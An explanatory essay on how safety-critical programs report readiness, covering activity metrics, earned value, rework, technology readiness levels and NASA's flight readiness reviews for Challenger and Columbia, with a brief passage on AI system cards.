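# How safety-critical programs report readiness and mislead themselves

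## What does it mean to report that a safety-critical program is ready?

A readiness report is a statement to a decision-maker about whether a system is fit to go into use. Engineers make such statements before a rocket launch, hospital staff before an operation, and software teams before a new system replaces an old one. A program is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, or do harm on a similar scale.

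Suppose an ambulance service plans to switch to new dispatch software on Monday. On the Thursday before, with nine minutes left in a meeting, the program manager shows a slide with forty-two lines. Forty-one are green, including those for staff training, servers and manuals. The other, "Radio interface: final test outstanding," is amber. This interface sends addresses from the call-taker's screen to the crew in the vehicle. If it fails on Monday, no ambulance will respond to calls for help, even if everything on the other forty-one lines works.

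### The terms

A restaurant about to open has the same structure on a smaller scale. When the manager tells the owners "we can open tomorrow", that sentence is a readiness report. The fire inspector's visit is a gate, a decision point that a program may pass only if it meets stated conditions: no certificate, no customers. The list on the kitchen wall, with 57 of 60 jobs crossed off, gives an activity metric, which is a count of work done. A trial dinner for forty friends gives outcome evidence, an observation that the system does what it must under the conditions it will meet. (Forty friends on a Tuesday are not a full house on a Saturday, so outcome evidence comes in degrees.)

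The gas supply is a critical dependency because the restaurant cannot work without it, however many other jobs the staff have finished. An extractor fan that cuts out after an hour is an open item, meaning a known problem, hazard or test that nobody has resolved. A misprint on the menu is also an open item, and the two weigh equally in a simple count. If the owners sign a note agreeing to open without the second fridge that their plan required, they have granted a waiver, a formal decision to proceed although a requirement is not met. A manager who sums up the kitchen as green and the drains as amber is using traffic-light status.

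Engineers have more precise terms for the difference between finishing the work and having a system that works. NASA's systems engineering rulebook, *NPR 7123.1D*, separates verification, which is proof that a product complies with its specification, from validation, which is proof that it accomplishes its intended purpose. A product can pass verification and fail validation if the specification left something out. The rulebook also distinguishes a review's entrance criteria, the minimum a program should have accomplished beforehand, from its success criteria, which the program must satisfactorily demonstrate to move on. Meeting the entrance criteria shows only that a program is ready to be reviewed.

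A green traffic-light rating can be a forecast, a comparison with a numerical threshold or a record of finished work, and an executive who sees only the color cannot tell which. In Britain, NISTA (2026), the authority that oversees large government projects, uses the colors to rate how likely a project is to deliver its objectives to time and cost. At the end of March 2026 it listed 189 projects: 29 green, 109 amber, 34 red and 17 exempt. The official who owns a project supplies the rating, unless NISTA has actively supported or independently assured the project in the previous six months, in which case NISTA substitutes its own. In the Australian state of Victoria, a project rates itself red on cost if it is likely to exceed its budget by more than 20 percent, and red on time if it is likely to run more than six months late, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's *Major Projects Performance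 Reporting 2025* (2026). SETP's *Flight Readiness Review* (2012), a set of slides from the Society of Experimental Test Pilots, begins its definition of green with the words "Tasks complete".

### From the engineer to the executive

Two days before the meeting at the ambulance service, an engineer has sent 200 recorded calls through the radio interface, and 197 have arrived. Each of the three lost calls came in during the same second as another call. The engineer does not know why they were lost, writes two pages about the problem, and asks for a test at Saturday-night volume. The test needs the radio supplier, who is free the week after next.

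The team leader reduces the two pages to a line for the weekly status sheet: "Interface 98.5% pass rate, load test to be scheduled." The figure is correct, but the line leaves out that calls vanish when they coincide, which happens on the service's busiest nights. The program manager, who has to fit forty-two lines on a slide, shortens the entry to "final test outstanding", which leaves out the fault altogether. An outstanding test sounds like paperwork, but an earlier test had already found something wrong. After the meeting, a director writes to the chief executive: "41 of 42 items green, one amber, on track for Monday." The chief executive can't tell from this which item is amber.

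Without lying, each person in this chain left out what the next reader seemed not to need. People further up could not restore what was missing because they had never seen it.

The example is invented, but real programs lose information in the same way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the space shuttle that broke apart on its return to Earth, describes how information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, until weak signals disappear. The Board's best-documented instance happened during the flight, not in the review before it. Engineers had assessed what a piece of foam might have done when it hit the shuttle during launch. Their briefing took 40 minutes even after cuts, and was reduced to a three-minute item in the mission managers' meeting. One slide had a title about the "conservatism" of the test data. The foam was, on one estimate,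 640 times larger than the objects in the data behind the damage model (later analysis put the ratio at 400), but this appeared only at the bottom of the slide. E-mails in which engineers at two NASA centers described their worries never reached the managers' team.

A color rating can omit a doubt, just as a slide can. Highways Magazine's *NISTA govt major projects rated unachievable* quotes the official commentary on the Lower Thames Crossing, a road tunnel east of London, in which the department recognizes "that there are still risks to delivery" and the project's owner, satisfied with the mitigations, rates it green. That may well be a sound judgment, but a minister who sees only the chart won't see that the department still recognizes risks.

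Reporting every hazard to senior managers doesn't solve the problem either. The shuttle program's list of critical items held 5,396 hazards, with waivers for 3,233 of the most serious, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a system of that size exceedingly difficult to manage. Managers can miss a decisive item in a list of five thousand as easily as on a one-line slide. Somebody has to summarize the hazards, and the summary has to include the critical dependency.

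### Five forms of readiness report

NASA's flight readiness review examines the tests, demonstrations, analyses and audits that bear on a safe launch. Reviewers receive an updated list of single point failures, the elements whose failure alone would cause the loss of the mission, the vehicle or the crew. NASA requires that reviewers have examined the open items and waivers and judged the remaining risk acceptable. A spacecraft can therefore be "ready" under the rules with known problems outstanding, and the reliability of that judgment depends heavily on how carefully reviewers examined them.

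US federal agencies may run an information system only with an authorization to operate. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *authorization to operate* as a senior official's decision to authorize the system and explicitly accept the risk. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the official decides based on a package consisting of an executive summary, a security and privacy plan, assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones. This form of readiness report is unusual in making one identifiable person responsible for whatever remains unfixed.

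The surgical checklist is far shorter. In the World Health Organization's manual (WHO, 2009), the operating team pauses before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. A coordinator, often a nurse, goes through the checks aloud and should stop the team from continuing until each is satisfactory. The manual also provides for a waiver. Without a working pulse oximeter, the device that tracks oxygen in the blood, the team may still operate to save life or limb, provided its members agree that they must. The reporter and the decision-maker stand a few feet apart, so little information is lost between them. The weak point is that someone can tick a box for a check that nobody made.

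In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a safety case is an organized argument that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting, together with the evidence behind it. A separate safety case report summarizes the argument. The ministry allows a project to pass a milestone with "caveats" where safety information is incomplete. It tells the responsible official to consider how users will learn of the resulting limits, who will enforce them, and whether several caveats might compound one another.

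AI developers publish system cards, which Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents evaluations from before deployment. The company that writes the card also decides whether to release the model, and the public reads the card after that decision is made. A card can also explain a decision against general release, as Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview did.

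A system card's summary can also misstate the card's own findings. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says that its reviewer skipped parts of it. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the card's executive summary, which had rated the alignment risk (roughly, the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low" where the body of the card had "very low". The error was on the side of caution, but the two are separate ratings. When Anthropic moved a later pair of models from "very low" to "low", it cited greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

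### False, beside the point, or ignored

When a launch goes wrong after a favorable report, people tend to call the report "bad", a word that covers at least three different failures.

A report may be false, for example if it marks the radio interface green when nobody has run the test. Whether the person who wrote it lied or was mistaken, an auditor can catch the false entry by comparing the report with the test log.

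A report may be true and still measure the wrong thing. "Forty-one of forty-two items complete" would pass any audit because the items are complete, but it has no bearing on whether an ambulance will move. This failure is probably the hardest to notice from inside the program, since every check against the records confirms the report. Sujan and colleagues (2016) relay a related criticism of safety cases, that poor practice had encouraged a "tick-box" approach in which people attend to compliance more than to the hazard.

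A report may also correctly warn of a danger, and the decision-maker may go ahead anyway. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recalls that before the shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, managers accepted the cold weather as a tolerable risk despite their engineers' concerns. An official who reads a warning, answers it and accepts the risk in writing has not ignored it, even if the system then fails. A better sign that a warning was ignored is that nobody answered it, or that the rules of the meeting gave it no weight. In the Columbia case, the Board faulted NASA managers for refusing the engineers' request for images of the shuttle while still leaving them to prove that a danger existed, when the burden should have been on showing that the flight was safe.

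Each kind of failure needs its own remedy. An independent audit exposes a false report but will still certify an irrelevant count, and a better measure doesn't help if an executive overrides it. Real cases also don't fit neatly into these categories. The Columbia slide did contain the decisive number, at the bottom. It was a correct report that managers ignored if one counts everything on the slide, but a report that misled them if one counts only what a listener could take in during three minutes.

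### The trouble with learning from disasters

Most of the detailed evidence on readiness reports comes from inquiries into failures. The Columbia Board worked for seven months, and successful launches don't get that kind of scrutiny. A weak readiness review can therefore go unnoticed if the flight goes well. Before STS-113, the flight preceding Columbia's, an earlier flight had shed foam that struck a booster. The readiness review cleared STS-113 by restating old assessments, and it flew safely. The head of the mission management team went back to that rationale only after foam had hit Columbia, and she called it "lousy". If Columbia had returned safely, the STS-113 review would probably still count as a success.

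An inquiry into a single disaster can establish how a report misled people, but hardly ever how often similar reports come before a safe launch. Without that comparison, investigators can't tell whether the flaws in a report made failure more likely. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 launches go ahead on flawed reports. If the flaws are harmless and 2 percent of all launches fail, investigators will find flawed reports behind 8 of the 20 failures, or 40 percent, which is the same share as among the successes. If instead 4 percent of launches with flawed reports fail and 1 percent of the others do, they will find flawed reports behind 16 of 22 failures, or 73 percent, compared with 39 percent of the successes. Investigators also search a failed program far harder than anyone searches a successful one, which inflates the share of failures with visible flaws.

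Hindsight also distorts, because a critic who knows the outcome easily assumes that the people involved knew more than they did. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, criticized the Challenger engineers for how they presented their case against launching. According to *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002), an article in Science and Engineering Ethics, he assumed they knew the temperature at every previous shuttle launch and inferred that they were incompetent. They had tried to get those temperatures but did not have them. Tufte also wrote the best-known critique of the Columbia slide, which the Board reprinted. His point about the line at the bottom is persuasive, but he made it after the accident, when everyone already knew which line mattered.

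## How can a program be 95 percent complete and still not be ready?

A program that has finished 190 of its 200 tasks is 95 percent complete. Suppose that three of the ten remaining tasks block the launch, and that the team has a 70 percent chance of finishing each one by the launch date. If the three are independent, the chance of finishing all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the program will probably miss its date.

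The completion figure counts every task equally, so it can be high even when a critical dependency is missing. The program isn't ready until all of its critical dependencies are in place. If the team spends the next week finishing the seven tasks that don't block the launch, completion rises to 98.5 percent, but the chance of launching on time stays at 34 percent.

Long lists of nearly certain items have the same problem. If each of twenty independent critical items has a 97 percent chance of being finished, the chance that all twenty will be finished is 0.97 to the twentieth power, or about 54 percent. A manager who asked about the items one at a time would hear twenty reassuring answers. For a 95 percent chance of finishing all twenty, each item would need a chance of about 99.7 percent.

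### When the items are not independent

Multiplying the chances is correct only if the items succeed or fail independently, and real items share suppliers, staff and equipment. Suppose all three blocking tasks need the same test rig, which has an 80 percent chance of arriving in time. With the rig, the team has an 87.5 percent chance of finishing each task, and without it, no chance. Each task still has a 70 percent chance overall, but the chance of finishing all three rises from 34 to 54 percent because the tasks now tend to fail together. If they always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 70 percent.

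When tasks compete for the same people, by contrast, engineers may be able to rescue one task only by neglecting another. Failures are then less likely to coincide, so at least one task is more likely to be late. In the worst case, where no two tasks fail together, the chance of finishing all three on time is only 10 percent.

Three estimates of 70 percent are therefore compatible with anything from 10 to 70 percent for the set, and twenty estimates of 97 percent with anything from 40 to 97. To narrow the range, somebody has to find out what the items have in common. (Shared causes are bad news for backups, though. Two emergency generators that draw on one fuel tank will stop together.)

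### Earned value

Many large programs use earned value management, which weights each piece of work by its budget instead of counting all tasks equally. Planned value is the budget for the work the plan calls for by a given date. Earned value is the budget for the work the team has completed by then, whatever it cost. The schedule performance index is earned value divided by planned value, and an index below 1 means the program is behind its plan.

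Take 200 tasks budgeted at $10,000 each, with a plan to finish ten a month for twenty months. The team finishes eight a month.

| Month | Planned value | Earned value | Schedule index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.00 million | $0.80 million | 0.80 |
| 20 (planned finish) | $2.00 million | $1.60 million | 0.80 |
| 22 | $2.00 million | $1.76 million | 0.88 |
| 24 | $2.00 million | $1.92 million | 0.96 |
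| 25 (actual finish) | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | 1.00 |

The plan has no work after month 20, so planned value stops at $2 million while earned value keeps climbing toward it. The schedule index therefore improves each month, even as the program gets later, and would reach exactly 1 at completion whether the program took 25 months or 60. The cost index, earned value divided by actual cost, doesn't have this defect because actual cost has no ceiling. Forecasters use both indexes to adjust the expected cost of the remaining work, according to *Project Future Performance*, part of the cost guide of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Which forecast is most accurate depends on how near the program is to completion.

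The schedule index is also an average, so a program can run ahead on easy work, fall behind on hard work and still have an index of 1. GAO's *Analyze Performance* therefore tells analysts to check whether late activities lie on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent activities, where any delay moves the finish date. That check helps with dates, but it can miss a critical dependency that isn't on the critical path. For example, a two-hour test of whether a hospital can restore its patient records from backup may have months of slack in the schedule and still be essential.

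Reported progress also depends on how a program awards credit. One method in GAO's *EVM Process* gives half the value of a work package when it starts and half when it ends. A team can then earn value just by starting packages, so GAO limits the method to short ones. Some work, such as program management, earns value as time passes and so is always on plan. If this work makes up 40 percent of a budget and the rest has an index of 0.80, the overall index is 0.88. GAO's rule of thumb is to scrutinize any program where such work exceeds 15 percent of the budget. GAO also warns against assigning too much of the budget to early tasks, because this hides problems until it is too late to correct them.

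### Finished work that has to be done again

All of these measures count finished work as sound. If a fifth of it has undiscovered faults, the program with 190 finished tasks has only 152 sound ones, which is 76 percent of 200, and 48 tasks remain instead of 10. If the team makes mistakes at the same rate in the remaining work, and each repair takes as long as the original task, it will have to do the equivalent of 60 tasks, six times what the report implies.

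*The Rework Cycle*, a March 1993 article by Kenneth Cooper, describes how flawed work accumulates while it is counted as done. Cooper was a consultant who built simulation models of large development projects. In these models, a team completes work, and some fraction of it, which Cooper calls "quality", never needs redoing. The rest enters a pool of undiscovered rework that everyone believes is done. Tests or later stages expose the errors, sometimes years afterward, when other people have already built on the flawed work. The corrections can contain errors too, so some items are redone several times.

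Cooper found quality values ranging from 0.90 to below 0.10 across dozens of projects. At 0.20, a team in effect does the work five times. Commercial software projects needed at most one and a half full cycles of rework, while advanced military aerospace programs typically needed at least four. Cooper acknowledges that the sample overrepresents troubled projects, since managers of smooth projects rarely call in consultants. Errors usually stayed hidden for a quarter to three-quarters of the time scheduled for the original design, or three to nine months for a design scheduled to take a year.

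Most engineering offices already keep the records needed to estimate quality. If designers issue 500 drawings at revision A and later have to reissue 350 of them at revision B, the quality of the revision A work was 1 − 350/500, or 0.30. An executive would learn more from this number than from hearing that all 500 drawings had been issued.

One of Cooper's clients had 1,000 people working on a development project that seemed to be between two-thirds and three-quarters complete. A year and another thousand staff-years later, it seemed no further along. The client called this the "Lost Year". By Cooper's reconstruction, a project in these conditions can be reported as 70 percent complete when only 30 percent of the work is really done. After the lost year, this project was still reported as about 70 percent complete, but 60 percent was really done. The team had made a lot of progress, much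 of it by finding and correcting work that earlier reports had counted as done.

Cooper defines real progress as the hours spent so far divided by the total hours the project eventually takes, so nobody can calculate it with certainty until the project is over. The percentages come from models the consultancy fitted to its clients' projects, so they are best read as estimates of how large the gap can get.

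### The 90 percent syndrome

The textbook chapter *Cost Control, Monitoring, and Accounting* repeats an old joke that defines a project as a collection of activities that are "ninety percent complete, over budget and late". Researchers call this the 90 percent syndrome, in which a project reaches about 90 percent on schedule and then stalls. Cooper attributes it to undiscovered rework, which can lead an honest manager to report 90 percent when only 75 or 80 percent is done.

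Abdel-Hamid (1988), in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, simulated a NASA software project and reached a different explanation. In the simulation, the syndrome came from two factors acting together: managers underestimated the job, and they could not see progress well enough to notice. Abdel-Hamid (1990), in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, explains the second factor. Unfinished software is hard to inspect, so programmers asked what fraction is done find it easiest to divide the time spent by the time budgeted. Early status reports then repeat the original plan. Scheduling software can produce the same error. GAO's *Statusing Progress* notes that an activity may have used 80 percent of its scheduled time with only 10 percent of the work done.

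The 1990 article gives figures for DE-A, a NASA project to write control software for a satellite. NASA estimated 16,000 program instructions, 1,100 person-days of work and 320 working days. The finished system had 24,400 instructions and took 2,200 person-days and 380 working days. A progress report based only on spending against the original budget would have reached 90 percent after 990 person-days, which was 45 percent of the effort the project eventually took. For most of design and coding, managers held to the original finish date although they could see the system growing. They hired heavily near the end because the software had to be frozen 90 days before launch.

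Percent complete is the amount of work finished divided by the total planned. Undiscovered rework inflates this figure because some of the work counted as finished isn't. Underestimation inflates it too, because the job is bigger than planned. Earlier testing corrects the first error and an honest new estimate corrects the second, and a program may well need both.

Neither account is based on a controlled comparison of real projects. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, which describes a later version of Abdel-Hamid's model, lists the 90 percent syndrome among the patterns the model reproduces. But models built on other assumptions reproduce it too, so reproducing it doesn't show which cause matters most.

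*Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) offers a third model and describes two chip projects with real dates. The plan for the first, which they call Rattlesnake, allowed 34 weeks and no redesign. The project was 79 percent done at its deadline. Tests of the prototype then revealed major problems, tests of the redesigned prototype revealed more, and the team finished in week 81. The second project, Python, was 73 percent done at its deadline in week 39. Its weekly progress then halved, from 1.8 to 0.9 percent, and it finished in week 69. Neither project had reached 90 percent by its deadline, so the syndrome's name is only approximate. A senior manager at a company they studied said that its estimates of how long a product would take could be off by the length of an entire project.

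Ford and Sterman's model reproduces Python's stall even with ample staff. In the model, the stall happens because stages overlap, so people start work from designs that are still changing, and errors surface several stages later. Increasing the overlap by half makes the simulated project finish 22 percent sooner, but raises the errors left in the product at completion from 5 to 6.7 percent of the project's scope. Even at "100 percent complete," the simulated product contains errors that reach the customer. Schedule pressure also makes the checks less thorough, which a count of completed tasks doesn't show. One engineer told Ford and Sterman that the team would still do its failure modes and effects analyses, which work out how each part could fail and what would follow, but less thoroughly than it otherwise would.

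### Technology readiness levels

NASA developed a scale that grades a technology by what people have demonstrated with it rather than how much work they have done. Each of its nine technology readiness levels requires its own evidence.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Published research on the basic principles |
| 2 | A written concept for a practical use, with its feasibility and benefits |
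| 3 | Analysis and experiments showing that the critical function works in principle |
| 4 | Laboratory tests of a rough version of the component |
| 5 | Tests of a more realistic version in a relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber |
| 6 | Tests of a system or subsystem prototype in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype working in the real operating environment |
| 8 | The final system, qualified by test and demonstration |
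| 9 | Results from successful operation on a real mission |

Suppose a spacecraft has five essential components, three at level 9, one at level 8 and one at level 3. The level 3 component exists only as a laboratory experiment, so the craft can't fly, yet the average level is 7.6, which suggests that it's almost ready. Averaging is also invalid because the levels are ranks, and the steps between them aren't equal. Going from 3 to 4 may take a month, while going from 6 to 7 may require a rocket launch. NASA's guidance gives a system the level of its least mature element, so a system counts as ready only when every element is ready.

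Taking the lowest level can still overstate readiness, because five components may each have reached level 6 without anyone having connected them. A level also applies only to a particular use of a technology. A valve that has worked for years in Earth orbit is not at level 9 for a probe to Venus, because it has not been proven in the heat and pressure there. The scale is useful only if decision-makers insist on it, and federal auditors have found US programs that passed their gates with immature technology.

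### When closing items becomes the goal

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Counts of closed items are easily distorted in this way.

Two hypothetical teams each have 40 open items and 40 working days before launch. Thirty-eight of the items are minor, take a day each and could safely wait until after launch. The other two block the launch and take twenty days each. Both teams work hard and report honestly, but the first is judged by its closure count, so it does the minor items first. On launch day it reports 95 percent closed and still has 38 days of work left on the blocking items. The second team starts with the blocking items, so it can launch even though it reports only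 5 percent closed.

A team can also improve the count without doing any work. If it splits each of 190 finished tasks into two and leaves the ten unfinished ones whole, completion goes from 95 to 97.4 percent. It can merge open items, move them to a later release or reclassify a hazard as a documentation issue. Each of these steps is sometimes legitimate, which makes abuse hard to spot from the totals.

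Cooper describes a firm whose practices encouraged high levels of "completion" before anyone tested the integrated prototype. The firm had a history of missing its announced release dates. After Cooper's analysis, it did much more of its testing earlier. Testing costs rose, but total time and cost fell significantly, and the release dates became more dependable. Cooper says the early discoveries were a bit "scary" to the managers at first, presumably because their progress figures now looked worse.

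### Why programs count activity anyway

Programs keep using activity metrics partly because end-to-end test results arrive late. A team can't run an end-to-end test on a half-built system, and such tests are the first thing to suffer when earlier work overruns, as they did before the US health insurance website HealthCare.gov launched in 2013. A task count is available from the first week and takes almost no effort. Full earned value takes more effort. *The time dependence of CPI and SPI for software projects* cites a 2000 study in which organizations that had not adopted it said that it was hard to apply and that small projects didn't need it.

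The same paper cites work from 1994 showing that such performance data do have predictive value. GAO's *Other Benefits of EVM* adds that the method separates cost and schedule variances by part of the program, so managers can see which part is in trouble while there is still time to act, and can move budget from areas that are doing well. A breakdown of late tasks is probably the best information available for deciding where to send three more engineers next month. GAO also suggests an inexpensive fix for one of the faults described above, which is to plan expected rework as a separate work package so that the baseline does not assume people get everything right the first time.

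Low completion counts are also more trustworthy than high ones. If half of a program's essential tasks are open a month before launch, the program is clearly in trouble, even without an end-to-end test. At 95 percent, the count doesn't show whether a program is ready, so a decision-maker has to look at the ten remaining tasks and at the evidence that the other 190 work.

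## How did NASA's flight readiness reviews clear problems that were still open?

At a flight readiness review, NASA's managers are supposed to examine all unfinished work closely, even when little remains. The space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and Boeing's Starliner capsule all passed this review even though engineers had already seen the faults that later endangered their crews. Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986 and Columbia during its return in 2003, killing seven people each time. In 2024, Starliner's two astronauts lost full control of the capsule near the International Space Station, but they regained it and survived.

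### From an anomaly to a signed certificate

Preparation for a shuttle review began with the previous flight. Engineers inspected the returned orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew), studied the launch photographs and listed what had gone wrong. A committee of managers called the Program Requirements Control Board then decided which problems to class as in-flight anomalies. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a particular NASA organization had to resolve each anomaly before the next launch, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew.

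At the flight readiness review, the office responsible for an open problem argued that it was safe to fly despite the problem. NASA calls this argument the "flight rationale". If senior managers accepted it, they signed a Certificate of Flight Readiness. One review in 2002 took place ten days before the planned launch. Managers could still raise concerns at a final meeting about two days before liftoff.

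NASA managers could take an anomaly off the list of open problems without fixing its cause by calling it an "accepted risk" or "no safety-of-flight issue". NASA's definitions of both labels required that the threat be "known and understood", so a problem that nobody could explain didn't qualify for either. An accepted risk also had to be impossible to eliminate completely and unlikely to recur.

### Challenger's "safety factor of three"

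The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On several flights, hot gas reached the rings and eroded them. In July 1985 NASA's Marshall center placed a launch constraint on the problem, which should have stopped flights until it was resolved. The center's booster manager then waived the constraint for every flight up to Challenger's last. On January 28, 1986, after a freezing night, a joint leaked and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

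In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman criticized NASA's reasons for flying despite erosion of the O-rings. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius. Officials compared the two depths and concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

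Feynman objected that NASA was misusing the term "safety factor." Engineers design a bridge to carry three times its expected load in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than anyone thought. Nothing should crack under the expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under ordinary traffic, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion likewise meant that the design had failed.

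NASA also had a formula for predicting erosion, fitted to measurements. Some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve and others half as high. A ring predicted to erode by one-third of its radius could therefore lose two-thirds from this scatter alone, which leaves a safety factor of 1.5, not three, to cover everything else. That includes the strength of the gas jet, which depended on holes in the putty and which nobody could predict.

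### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman remarked that it was unclear whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

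Over the whole shuttle program, NASA flew 135 missions and lost two orbiters, or about 1 per 68 missions. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39 percent if the true risk had been 1 in 100 on each flight, and about one in a million if it had been 1 in 100,000.

Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with managers, about the risk of main engine failure. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000. Engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. The Marshall engineers' own managers used 1 in 100,000, which was lower than their engineers' estimate by a factor of more than 300.

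### The turbine-blade rule

The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. Feynman examined them anyway to see whether the weak reasoning extended beyond the boosters. He found that NASA had loosened a certification rule several times when the hardware failed to meet it.

NASA seems to have started with a rule from civil aviation. To certify an engine for a given running time, engineers had to run two sample engines for twice that time without a failure. NASA at first expected to certify engines for ten missions, so each sample would have to last twenty. But mechanics had to replace major parts so often that NASA applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines, and it gave up on certifying for ten missions.

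Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump. US aviation regulators count a cracked blade as a failure, because otherwise the doubled running time provides no real margin. NASA set the running-time limit at 1,375 seconds, adjusted to full power, which was when the earliest crack had appeared.

| Way of setting the limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Half the time at which inspectors first found a crack | about 690 seconds |
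| The whole of that time (NASA's rule) | 1,375 seconds |
| Half of a 3,800-second run that produced no cracks | 1,900 seconds |
| Counting only a broken blade as a failure | no failures so far |

Anyone who objected that the safety factor of two had been lost was told that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, which made the 1,375-second limit look cautious. But two other turbines that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. The crack found at 1,375 seconds might have formed at any time after 1,100 seconds, when inspectors had last seen the blades intact, and later experiments produced cracks at 1,150. Feynman notes that NASA needed a high limit because Challenger was going to fly with an engine very close to it.

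NASA's last argument was that only a broken blade counted as a failure. If cracks always grow slowly, inspectors can find them between flights and mechanics can replace the blades, which makes cracking a maintenance problem. Feynman allowed that this might be true. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, and no blade had broken. Redesigned blades had not cracked yet. But NASA adopted this more lenient definition after its blades had failed the stricter one, and it based the change on evidence from three engines.

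### Foam that NASA "closed" by repairing the tiles

NASA's original requirements did not allow the shuttle's external fuel tank to shed debris. The orbiter's heat-protection tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. In June 1983, on flight STS-7, a 19-by-12-inch piece of insulating foam came off the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where struts joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. Managers correctly classed this as an in-flight anomaly.

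At the next flight's readiness review, the orbiter's managers reported the anomaly closed because technicians had repaired the tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing in the review's documents about correcting the loss of foam. The record of the repair was accurate, but the repair fixed only the damage and not its cause, so the next tank was as likely to shed foam as the last one.

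NASA closed later debris problems on various grounds, and some were better than others.

| Flight | Problem | Ground for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-27R, 1988 | Debris from a booster knocked off a tile | NASA would use an improved material on the booster |
| STS-32R, 1990 | Bipod foam loss | Engineers suspected trapped gas and made vent holes |
| STS-45, 1992 | Gouges in a wing panel | "Unexplained", but "most likely orbital debris" |
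| STS-50, 1992 | Bipod foam loss and the largest area of tile damage to date | One office accepted the risk; another said there was no safety issue |
| STS-87, 1997 | Heavy foam loss elsewhere on the tank | After nine more flights, losses had fallen to an "acceptable level" |

The change after STS-27R at least dealt with the source of the debris. The vent holes were also meant to fix a cause, though the Board's experiments pointed to other mechanisms. After STS-87, engineers reduced foam loss to its earlier level, which had never met the requirement. By then, managers regarded foam loss as a matter of repairs between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this "normalization of deviance", meaning that repeated departures from a standard come to seem normal.

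### An "action" instead of an anomaly

On October 7, 2002, STS-112 lost a chunk of bipod foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which struck a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing the loss as an in-flight anomaly. NASA had done so for every earlier bipod loss it had noticed, but this time the Program Requirements Control Board refused. It instead assigned the tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction by December 5, although the next flight, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. NASA later postponed the deadline until after the planned return of the following flight, Columbia's STS-107.

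The engineering analysis of the cause wasn't due yet, so managers at the STS-113 review on October 31 saw two slides instead. The rationale for flying was that foam had never caused "Safety of Flight" damage in 112 flights, that the people who applied it each had over 20 years' experience, and that the chance of losing foam hadn't changed. It also included the false claim that nobody had changed the ramp's design since an earlier flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that an unchanged chance also meant the next flight was just as likely to lose foam as earlier ones.

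NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area again. It based this on 61 flights, starting just after an earlier bipod loss, which left out three known cases. It also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, though nobody had seen the right one shed foam. One loss in 61 flights gives 98.4 percent. Counting 122 ramps instead of 61 flights gives 99.2 percent, which may be how the office got its figure. When the Board had NASA go through its images again, it found seven losses from the left ramp, including Columbia's, in 72 launches with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19 percent.

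At the review, NASA's head of safety questioned the rationale, and the participants agreed to describe foam loss as an accepted risk instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new label required no change to the tank, and they then signed the certificate. By NASA's definition, an accepted risk had to be understood and unlikely to recur, and foam loss was neither.

Program rules required reviewers to discuss open anomalies but not open actions. The STS-112 foam loss had been classed as an action, so the review documents for Columbia's flight, STS-107, contain no discussion of it. A manager could follow the rules and cover every agenda item without learning that the cause was still unknown. The Board thought discussing the earlier foam loss might have made managers take the foam strike on Columbia more seriously, though nobody can know.

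### The date behind the review

NASA would have had to resolve an anomaly before it could launch STS-113. Delaying that flight beyond early December would have kept the space station's crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made NASA miss its target of launching Node 2, a section of the station, on February 19, 2004.

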